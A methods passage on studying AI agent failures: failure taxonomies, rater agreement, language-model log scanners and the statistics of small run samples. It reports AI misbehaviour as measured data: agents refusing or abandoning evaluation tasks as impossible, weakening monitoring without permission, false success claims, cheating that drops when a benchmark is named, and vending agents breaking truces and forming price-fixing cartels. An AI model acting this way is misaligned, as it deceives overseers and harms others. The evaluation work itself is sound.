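Whatever the rule, the team should calculate kappa from the original independent labels, because discussion raises agreement. It then needs to test any revised definition on fresh runs. *AgentRx* froze its definitions before applying them to the remaining runs, and it developed them without using one whole group of runs. A lone researcher with 40 failures could write the definitions from 25 and keep the other 15 for a friend to label. Relabelling one's own runs a month later is better than nothing, but it tests only whether the researcher is consistent, not whether the definitions make sense to anyone else.

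### How MAST came about

The best-known scheme for classifying agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, published in 2025. Its developers studied 150 traces, or records of runs, from systems in which several language-model agents work together. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The modes include ignoring the task's specification, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. The developers later released more than 1,600 traces annotated with the help of a language model.

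Three annotators independently labelled the same 15 traces with MAST and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high for judgements of this kind. A mode that occurs in 5% of runs would appear, on average, less than once in 15 traces, so the figure is little evidence of how reliably people recognise the rarer modes. It does show that trained annotators could apply the scheme as a whole and mostly agree, which has never been shown for many home-made schemes.

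MAST's developers also did not claim to cover every possible failure, and its coverage is uneven in practice. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match MAST to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. Two fitted, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, did not clearly match any single failure mode.

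### Why successful runs are needed

A classification built only from failures can't show whether the same behaviour also occurs when things go well. Suppose the newsletter agent ignored an error message in each of the three weeks in which something went wrong. The researcher might conclude that ignoring errors caused the bad weeks, but if the agent also ignored one in every good week, this wouldn't explain why some weeks went badly and others didn't.

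Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, with agents that debated questions over several rounds. They built their categories from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, mostly by having language models summarise and group the errors. To test the categories, they had three people annotate each of 200 of these debates. The annotators first described in their own words what had gone wrong, without seeing the categories. The team could match 93.4% of the errors the annotators described to a specific category, and 98.1% to a broader one.

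Collecting the descriptions first was a good precaution, because people who have read a list of categories tend to see what is on it. Matching the descriptions to categories still required judgement, and almost any description will fit a broad enough category. When the annotators labelled the debates with the categories in view, the overlap between their sets of labels was 0.73 for specific categories and 0.82 for broad ones. This measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of labels two people share divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them, and unlike kappa it does not correct for chance agreement.

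Pitre and colleagues had a language model list the errors in 500 debates that had ended in the right answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Someone who finds an error in a failed run and stops there has therefore learned very little about why the run failed.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
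| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

A third of the failed debates contained a reasoning error, but these errors were equally common in the successful debates, so they do not distinguish failure from success. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

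That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. A group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will nearly always give a wrong answer, so the label comes close to restating that the debate failed. The labelling instructions for failed debates also presupposed a failure, whereas those for successful debates did not. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference and interpret only large gaps. They think it explains the odd result that communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successes but only 18.4% of failures.

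*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes a similar comparison using MAST. For Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves a faulty result, occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. The gap was similar for both models, but the label is a poor warning sign by itself for GPT-OSS-120B because it also applies to half of that model's successful runs.

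In a small experiment, one person can mix good and bad weeks together and remove the ending of each transcript before a second person labels it. The same labelling instructions need to apply to good and bad weeks, and the category definitions can't depend on the outcome. "False Success Claim", for example, requires that the run failed, so its rate among successful runs is zero whatever the agents did.

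### When raters agree on the answer but not the reason

Even when a category looks well defined, other raters may not reproduce its labels. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure a failure called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages, and a fixed inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each type of failure. Collapse was the category the inspector found most often for every model.

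Much of that result came from the order of the tests. Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, but the program assigned a single label and tried Collapse first. When Beesetty tried every possible order, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Anyone who sorts failures by stopping at the first match on a list has the same problem. The remedy is to allow several labels per run and report how often they occur together.

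Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers that the speakers considered wrong, they and the inspector agreed on whether Collapse was present in 51% of cases, compared with 46% expected by chance (kappa 0.093). Both found Collapse in 38 of these answers and neither found it in 34, while the inspector alone found it in 56 and the speakers alone in 14.

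To test whether the category was too vague to use, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same answers. On the 121 answers with a clear verdict from both people, the two humans agreed with a kappa of 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. The inspector's instructions, however, differed from theirs. For example, they covered parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human version covered only parts it had noticed and included an example. When the same Claude model received the human instructions, its kappa with the second group of speakers rose to 0.636 on the answers for which it gave a verdict. Small differences in wording can evidently affect agreement a great deal, so two people sorting failures should use the same written instructions.

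Part of the remaining disagreement came from the test itself. The inspector had labelled 66.2% of the wrong answers as Collapse, while the first group of speakers had labelled only 36.6% that way. Beesetty looked for where the gap was largest and found two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause. The models had mostly solved the problems as translated, but the inspector had recorded the mismatch with the reference answer as a failure of reasoning. With those two problems removed in every language, the rates were 56.5% and 48.2%.

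Even then, kappa was only 0.180 because the two sides often marked different answers, though their totals were similar. Beesetty points out that overall rates and model rankings can be stable despite poor agreement on individual items, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The sample was too small to test whether the rankings would hold. In a small experiment, a rate of "about half" may still be right despite a low kappa, but the individual labels are much less reliable. Researchers should not use them to pick out runs for closer study or to explain why a particular run failed.

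Raters may not use "cannot tell" even when it is offered. The first group of speakers never chose the equivalent option in 179 judgements, while the second group chose it 21 times in 142. Including an unclear case in the practice runs would help raters see that the answer is acceptable.

### Using an existing scheme or making one

Using an existing scheme saves work and allows comparison with published results. It is usually better than writing a new one when the experiment resembles the one the scheme was developed from, or when there are too few failures to define categories from some and test the definitions on others. With 12 failures, new categories would mostly describe those 12 runs.

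MAST is an awkward fit for the newsletter agent because that agent works alone. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, notes that several MAST modes can occur only when agents communicate. A lone agent has no colleague's advice to ignore, so a score of zero for that mode is not a sign of good behaviour. MAST can also be an awkward fit for systems with several agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that three modes, including loss of conversation history, assume a shared process and do not arise in its setting, where each agent keeps its own context.

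A team can quickly test whether an existing scheme is enough by labelling about 20 failures with it. If a quarter of them end up in "other", or if the failures that prompted the project all land in one broad category, the team needs at least some categories of its own. It can still link these to the existing scheme. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* matches each of its failure modes to the nearest one in MAST and marks whether the failure is the same, is more acute in the new setting, has a different meaning there, or has no equivalent in MAST. A small project could do this with one extra column in its spreadsheet.

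That column should contain the borrowed category's full name and definition, not just its number. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists MAST's mode 2.4 as withholding information, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes it as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. Combining the two sets of results by number would therefore count different failures as the same one. A team that borrows a scheme also has to measure its own agreement, because the published kappa measures agreement among different raters on different runs.

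## Reading logs with programs and language models

Two people can sort 40 failures by hand, but someone has to find the failures first, and the transcripts are often too long to read in full. A scanner, which is a program or language model that searches logs for a defined pattern, can quickly list passages that may contain failures. The researcher still has to find out how many of these are false alarms and how many failures the scanner missed.

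### Searches that cost almost nothing

A researcher can investigate the newsletter agent's false count without a language model. A text search for "140" in the saved prompts, notes and tool results would list every place the figure appears, and the earliest one probably shows where it came from. A short program could also compare the number in each Friday report with the last number the mailing service returned. The program would miss a count spelled out in words, but it would give the same answer every time and cost nothing to repeat over 50 runs.

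Simple counts can also undermine a headline result. In a study of 6,390 transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute gave nine models from two developers, which it calls A and B, ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string and enter it through a submission tool. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The researchers then plotted the number of messages in each transcript. Most had between 100 and 800, but about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, had around 800. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually typed into the submission tool. The scaffold treated each apology as a wrong answer and let the attempt continue. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

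B4 had therefore refused in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was poor evidence of what it could do. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have attributed its failures to a lack of ability. The institute thinks B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, though it did not test this.

Other counts identified models that had given up less obviously. With this scaffold, nearly every message from the model should contain a tool call, but for B1, B2 and B3 the share was below 75%. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. The long messages tended to come where tool calls stopped. One of A1's began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection" and explained that the task was impossible. Token counts also showed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had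 set it to "high".

Counting the reasons runs stopped is just as easy. On the programming test Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex with the same scaffold. According to a profile of the research group Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, an analysis with the group's log-reading tool, Docent, traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Anyone who had recorded why each run stopped could have found the difference in time-outs with one line of code.

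Counting transcripts can give a different result from counting messages. A keyword search by the UK AI Security Institute found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of the transcripts from model B5 and a usage-policy warning in 31%. When a language model checked messages one at a time in a smaller set of transcripts, it flagged a negligible share of B5's messages. Both results could be right, because a single refusal among 300 messages is enough to count the whole transcript but barely changes the percentage of messages flagged.

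### From keyword search to a four-way label

In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the institute, published a procedure for this kind of work in seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the logs into a database.
3. Explore them, by hand and then with simple tools.
4. Narrow the question to signals that a scanner could detect.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Validate it against human labels.
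7. Use the results.

In their worked example, models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and the team wanted to know whether the test had worked as intended. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

The team's first scanner looked for refusals by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few, but the models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words. The search could also produce false alarms, since an agent might say sorry for a typing error.

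The team then narrowed the question to whether refusals explained the failures, and had a language model give each transcript one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses at some point but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

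The scanner read whole transcripts, because a model that refuses at first may comply later. The team tried it on 10 transcripts, then on 20. In these trials, the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so the team changed the prompt to clarify the scanner's job.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled transcripts by hand and compared the answers. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. F1 combines them:

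F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 samples, the scanner detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 and assigned the four labels with 99.0% accuracy, or about four mistakes.

While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some models gave up on a task after using few tokens, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The team added such cases to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same validation set.

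The new rule settles how to label these transcripts, but it gives the same label to agents that stopped for different reasons. An agent might call a task unsolvable because it is unwilling to continue, because it has run out of ideas, or because the task really is unsolvable, as many in ExploitGym were. If the newsletter agent gave up because the mailing service was down, the rule would count that as a refusal. A small project would do better to use a separate label, such as "stopped and said the task was impossible", and to check the tool results from just before the agent stopped.

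The near-perfect scores also call for some caution, because only one researcher supplied the labels and the revised definition was not tested on new transcripts. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. This discrepancy matters because Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again when its model changes. Refusals are also among the easier behaviours to recognise, so scanners for other behaviours will probably do worse.

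### Inspect Scout and Docent

The refusal scanner runs in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs built with the institute. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool reads transcripts from Inspect, Claude Code and several commercial logging services, and researchers can add other sources. It offers both text-pattern and language-model scanners and can compare their results with human labels. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has identified its task as a test, and for calls to missing tools.

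By default, the Scout function that turns a transcript into text for the scanning model leaves out system messages, where many scaffolds put the agent's rules. This could mislead a researcher looking for instructions the agent broke. For example, a scanner that never receives the rule against emailing strangers can't check whether the newsletter agent broke it.

Scout also has options that save money. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* recommends starting with about ten transcripts and storing the model's answers, so that the researcher pays only for new answers when scanning more transcripts. Several providers offer batch processing, typically at half the normal price, if the researcher can wait up to 24 hours.

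With Docent, the researcher describes a question to a coding agent, which writes a plan with two kinds of steps. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes structured queries, which filter, count and average the data without a language model, and reading steps, which make one model call for each row that a query returns. A query that selects 100 transcripts therefore leads to 100 calls. Another reading step can group the 100 answers into categories. The researcher can require approval before any reading step runs, and when a plan is run again, Docent reuses the results of unchanged steps.

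Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a valid one. It advises asking for the same measurement on each transcript and comparing the results yourself. For the newsletter, "How many times did the agent check the subscriber count?" is a better question than "Which of these agents was more careful?" Transluce also warns that models are more likely to invent an answer when the transcripts don't contain one, for example when asked why a server was slow.

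Scout is probably the better choice for someone comfortable with a little Python, since it keeps the definitions and settings in files that other people can rerun. Docent suits a researcher who has many transcripts and no clear question yet. Both tools usually send text to an outside company, so the newsletter's owner should use the copy of the log without subscribers' addresses.

### How far to trust a language model's labels

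*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) tested a language model as a rater on 225 runs of agents that handle industrial maintenance questions. In one run, the tool for detecting anomalies in a cooling system returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. The study calls such unsupported statements and actions hallucinations. A human reviewer and the model each judged every run, and 224 runs had complete labels.

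| | Reviewer found a hallucination | Reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the run | 141 | 36 |
| Model passed the run | 12 | 35 |

The model's recall was 141/153, or 92.2%, and its precision was 141/177, or 79.7%. However, it also flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, about half. Precision stayed high because hallucinations were so common. A program that flagged every run would have had a precision of 68.3% and perfect recall. The false alarms are easier to see in kappa, which was only 0.456, and in Scout's default measure, balanced accuracy, which would be 71%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean runs that the scanner does not flag.

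Agreement also depended on the type of error. Kappa was 0.613 for skipped or invented steps and 0.595 for false facts, but 0.211 for conclusions that did not follow from their premises and 0.176 for references to things that had never appeared in the run. Of the errors the reviewers marked, the model found four of the 21 faulty conclusions and three of the 17 false references. The newsletter agent would make a false reference if it cited "Tuesday's count of 140" when it had made no count on Tuesday.

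Badave and colleagues plausibly attribute the weak results to the need to compare several steps, but the instructions may also have contributed. The paper defines a false reference as one to anything absent from the run's history, while the model's prompt mentioned only entities, systems or tools that do not exist. The prompt also had no separate place for tool results.

The human labels have a weakness too. The paper says the reviewers were blind to the model's verdicts, but it also says each reviewer's file included the verdicts, with an instruction to ignore them at first. If some reviewers looked at them early, the true agreement is lower than the published figures.

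Two language models can also disagree. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate failed runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures and online shopping. The models' agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.230 to 0.641. Their agreement on its location, measured by F1, ranged from 0.506 to 0.732. Two step ranges counted as a match if they overlapped by at least half.

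These figures probably overstate the models' agreement, because both models started from the same draft annotations and the comparison covers only failures that both marked as central. Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest kappas to more complex sets of categories. However, one of those two tasks had only six categories, while a task with 15 categories had a kappa of 0.525. The two tasks also had the longest runs, at around 100 steps each, so length may partly explain the low agreement. Human experts settled the disagreements about central failures.

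Language models do better when the question is whether the agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of judging 931 runs of phone-operating agents, using five models, in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their own simple prompt reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash and often did as well as more elaborate methods. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing them, so some of the remaining errors may be on runs that people also find hard to judge.

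Switching the model behind one of the other methods changed its accuracy from 80.1% to 90.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that two of the models made opposite kinds of mistakes, with one tending to reject real successes and the other to accept failures. A small team can therefore scan its logs with models from two companies and read the cases where they disagree. Using two companies also ensures that at least one model comes from a different company than the agent's model, which matters because language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. The two models can still make the same mistake, so the team should also read some of the cases where they agree.

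### When the failure is rare

Many of the failures researchers most want to find are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions. When failures are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

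Suppose a log has 10,000 messages and 100 of them contain a false report. A scanner with 92% recall finds 92 of these. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 messages, it raises 495 false alarms, so only 92 of its 587 flags, or 16%, are correct. Checking every flag would take almost ten hours at a minute each. The scanner classifies 95% of all the messages correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

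Someone who published the raw share of flagged messages would report 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. A formula can correct this if the error rates are known:

estimated rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

estimated rate = (0.0587 − 0.05) / (0.92 − 0.05) = 0.01

When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the researcher put the false-alarm rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point would take more than 7,000 hand-labelled clean messages. A small team should therefore report how many cases it confirmed by reading and leave the correction to larger studies.

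Narrowing the search is more useful. Perhaps only 1,000 of the 10,000 messages contain claims about results, and a simple text search can find them. If all 100 false reports are among them, the same scanner still finds 92 but raises only 45 false alarms, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. A program can check whether a quoted passage appears there.

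### Looking for what the scanner missed

Reading only the messages that the scanner flagged gives an estimate of its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, someone also has to read messages that it did not flag.

In the example, the scanner did not flag 9,413 messages, eight of which contain false reports. A random sample of 300 of these messages would most likely contain none of the eight. But finding none would also be compatible with false reports in about 1% of the unflagged messages. That would mean about 94 missed cases and a recall of about 49% instead of 92%. A random sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a kind of failure that the definition left out, such as the unannounced falsehoods that the AI Village's search for deception missed.

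The team should do the rest of its reading where misses are more likely, such as in messages that matched a keyword but that the language model did not flag, messages it labelled with low confidence, and the agent's final reports. For each group, the team should record how many messages there were and how many it read. If 400 unflagged messages mention a subscriber count, and a random sample of 100 contains two false counts, the best estimate is eight false counts among the 400. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the scanner needs work.

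A team can also test the scanner by planting failures. It could copy 20 clean transcripts, insert a false report into each, and count how many the scanner flags. Invented failures tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the scanner's recall on real failures is probably lower. A scanner that finds only 12 of the 20 isn't ready to use.

### A reading plan for ten hours

If the runs are short, a team may not need a language model. The reviewers in the industrial study took 8 to 12 minutes per run, so 40 runs would take between five and eight hours at that pace. The following plan is for longer runs, such as 40 runs of the newsletter agent with 500 messages each. Times are in person-hours, so two people working together for 45 minutes count as 1.5 person-hours.

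| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Write one question and a definition of the failure, with exclusions |
| 1 hour | Count messages, tool calls, errors and reasons for stopping; search for key words and figures; open the most extreme runs |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | Read two runs in full and the start and end of ten others |
| 1 hour | Write a scanner, try it on ten runs, correct the prompt and start the full scan as a batch |
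| 1 hour 30 minutes | Two people separately label the same 40 passages, half of them flagged, without seeing the scanner's answers |
| 2 hours | Read other flagged passages with about five messages on either side |
| 1 hour | Read other unflagged passages, half chosen at random and half from likely places |
| 30 minutes | Write up the definition, the scanner's model and prompt, and the counts |

The scan should be affordable. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement, using GPT-4.1 on each message separately. At that price, 40 transcripts would cost about £13 per question, or less with a batch discount. The institute had first tried scanning whole transcripts but found the message-by-message results more reliable. Scanning separate messages works for a refusal, which fits in one message. To detect a false count, the scanner should receive both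 the message containing the count and the tool result it contradicts.

In two hours, the team can read about 60 flagged passages at two minutes each. If the scanner flags 300, the team should read a random 60, because the first 60 on the list may all come from the same few runs. The team could then report that the scanner flagged 300 passages, that they read 60 at random and confirmed 21, and that they found one missed case among 30 unflagged passages. They should also report how many runs the 21 confirmed cases came from, since one bad note in an agent's memory could account for most of them.

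## What a handful of runs can establish

However carefully a team reads its logs, it can find only the failures that happened to occur in the runs it paid for. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, and the runs do not influence each other, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one run does not show the behaviour, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of the n runs shows it.

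| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

Five runs will almost certainly reveal something an agent does half the time, but will usually miss something it does one time in 20. For behaviours with rates in between, two small teams can get different results without either making a mistake. If each team runs the same agent five times, and the agent has a 20% chance of inventing a figure in any run, there is a 44% chance that only one team sees an invented figure.

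### When nothing goes wrong

A set of clean runs puts a limit on how common a failure can be. The usual upper bound is the highest rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p this gives the "rule of three":

upper 95% bound ≈ 3/n

If a failure appears in none of n runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is 15% for twenty clean runs. This shortcut overestimates the limit for very few runs, where the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. For five runs the exact formula gives 45%, so an agent that misreports in nearly half its runs could still produce five clean ones. A run that hit a spending limit before the agent had a chance to fail should not count as clean.

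One run with one failure is even less informative about the rate, since the exact 95% interval goes from 2.5% to 100%. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Lukas Petersson (2026) calls this the "N = 1 problem". He co-founded Andon Labs, which puts agents in charge of real and simulated businesses. One of these businesses, a radio station run by Google's Gemini, received a request for a song strongly associated with Nazi marching and played it. The company could not set up hundreds of stations to find out how often this would happen, so it copied the station's history up to that point and replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the replays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

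The gap between Grok and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be luck. But zero out of 25 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. At that rate, a station that received one such request a week would play about six of these songs a year. The replays also all use the same history and request, so another thousand would give a more precise rate for that moment but wouldn't show how the models handle other stations or songs.

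### Many events in one run

A run can contain hundreds of tool calls and dozens of reports, so it is tempting to count those instead of runs. This works only if the events in a run are independent, and they rarely are. A standard correction is:

effective number of events = total events / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of events per run and r is the correlation between events in the same run. If r is 0, two events from one run are no more alike than two from different runs, and if r is 1, every event in a run turns out the same way. Five runs with 40 labelled events each give 200 events. If r is 0.5, those 200 events carry about as much information as 10 independent ones (200/20.5).

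Making the runs longer hardly helps. With 80 events per run, the effective number of events rises from 9.8 to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, the number of runs divided by r. Ten runs with 20 events each also give 200 events, but these are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

Failures within a run are often highly correlated because the agent's history and notes carry one mistake forward. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3-mini, while managing a simulated vending machine, began typing its tool calls as ordinary text and then failed to make a working call for about 1,300 messages. Someone counting messages would record about 1,300 failures, but the agent made one mistake and never recovered from it.

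Counts of dramatic events are also hard to interpret without knowing how the events were spread across runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Eleven broken truces in a single game would be much weaker evidence about Opus 5 than two in nearly every game.

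Five runs are too few to estimate r reliably, so a small team is better off giving the count for each run, such as "1, 1, 2, 0 and 23 false reports".

### Five runs of a vending machine

Vending-Bench is a good test of what five runs can show, because its task is simple but its results vary enormously. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, have it loaded into the machine and set prices. They ran each of nine models five times, with up to 2,000 messages per run. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

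Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. o3-mini averaged $907, yet it made a profit in four runs out of five, compared with three for Sonnet. A difference of one run in five could easily be luck, so these results don't show which model was more reliable.

An average can also fail to match any actual run. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a single sale, and the other did well, but their average of $572 looks like a small profit. If the four failures all ended near the model's minimum of $476, the successful run must have ended at about $955.

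Some of the failures were strange. One Sonnet agent decided that its business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. But Backlund and Petersson found that the failures usually began in the same way. On the morning of an expected delivery, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, when they would only arrive later that day. It tried to stock the machine, failed, and then looked for someone to blame or gave up.

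The same mistake appeared in several models, so chance is a poor explanation for it, though chance may well have determined which runs it ruined. The mistake could still be an artefact of the simulator, because every run used the same one with the same misleading delivery dates, and fifty more runs would have had them too. The failure to recover is better evidence about the models, since they could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours and checking the stock again.

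A small sample can also undermine an argument about causes. Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents failed because their memory had filled up. For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the memory became full, and found a correlation of only 0.167. That correlation rests on nine pairs of averages, and one pair probably comes from a single run. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum are identical for both net worth ($273.70) and units sold (118), which would be unlikely across five runs.

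Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation between the day an agent's memory fills and the day its sales stop is 0.81 across the other eight models. This is very little evidence for or against the idea that full memories cause failures, because an agent that does more each simulated day will reach both points in fewer days. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before, which counts against a simple memory explanation.

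Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Its leaderboard lists five-run averages, including $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. The $245 difference between the two Claude models could easily be luck. Whether Astra's lead over Opus 5 could also be luck depends on what "±" means. If it is the standard deviation, the typical spread between runs, the lead is about four times its own standard error and luck is very unlikely. If it is the standard error of each average, the lead is less than twice its own standard error and luck remains possible. A team that publishes a "±" should define it, and with only five runs it could also print every result.

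### Why something odd always turns up

Suppose there are 100 strange things an agent might do, each with an independent 1% chance of occurring in any run. The chance of seeing at least one of them is 63% in one run and 99.3% in five. Whichever behaviour appears, the researcher can truthfully say that it had less than a 5% chance of appearing in the five runs. The statement is misleading because the researcher would have said the same about any of the other 99.

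Written predictions help with behaviours that someone thought of in advance. To test behaviours that nobody predicted, the team can split its runs. With 20 runs, it might read eight freely, choose one or two interesting behaviours, and define them. It then counts those behaviours in the other 12 runs. This is a fair test because the team chose and defined the behaviours before anyone read those runs. The sample is smaller, but 12 runs still have a 93% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in a fifth of runs. The team should keep its list short, because ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

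Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five competitive games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 started every price-fixing cartel. The company called the result striking, noted that it had only five runs, and ran 24 more. The additional runs appear to come from a different business simulation, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

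Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical calculation, gives about a 10% chance of a gap at least that large in either direction if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. With the same proportions in 24 runs per model, that chance would have been below 1%. The new runs make the original pattern more believable but don't settle the matter. The new count also covers whether a cartel formed, which is not quite the same as who started it.

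A very large difference takes fewer runs to establish. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none of four. If the two were equally prone to collude, a split this extreme would occur about one time in 200. However, Opus 5.5 played against different rivals, which might account for some of the change.

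The result is also much stronger evidence that the two sets of games differed than that Opus 5.5 rarely colludes. Four games without collusion are consistent with a collusion rate of up to 53%. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so it did have opportunities. If those decisions were independent, the upper bound would be about 10%, but they came from only four games, so the true bound is probably between 10% and 53%.

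Choosing what to measure can mislead in a similar way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that a user of the forum LessWrong ran over a couple of days. Because such measurements are expensive, peralice tested only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in an earlier post. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

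This is a reasonable way to save money, since results that predate Fable 5.2 can't have been influenced by how it happened to behave. The choice of environment needs more care, because Fable 5.2 cheats on the one chosen. Its average over the whole benchmark was about 10%, so 34% is not its typical rate. If the 34% includes the runs used to single out this environment, it is probably a little too high, because an environment that stands out usually does so partly by luck.

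### Surprises that separate explanations

Even a behaviour that certainly happened, and happens often, may reveal nothing about its cause. A surprise is informative if rival explanations give it different probabilities. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation under explanation A / chance under explanation B

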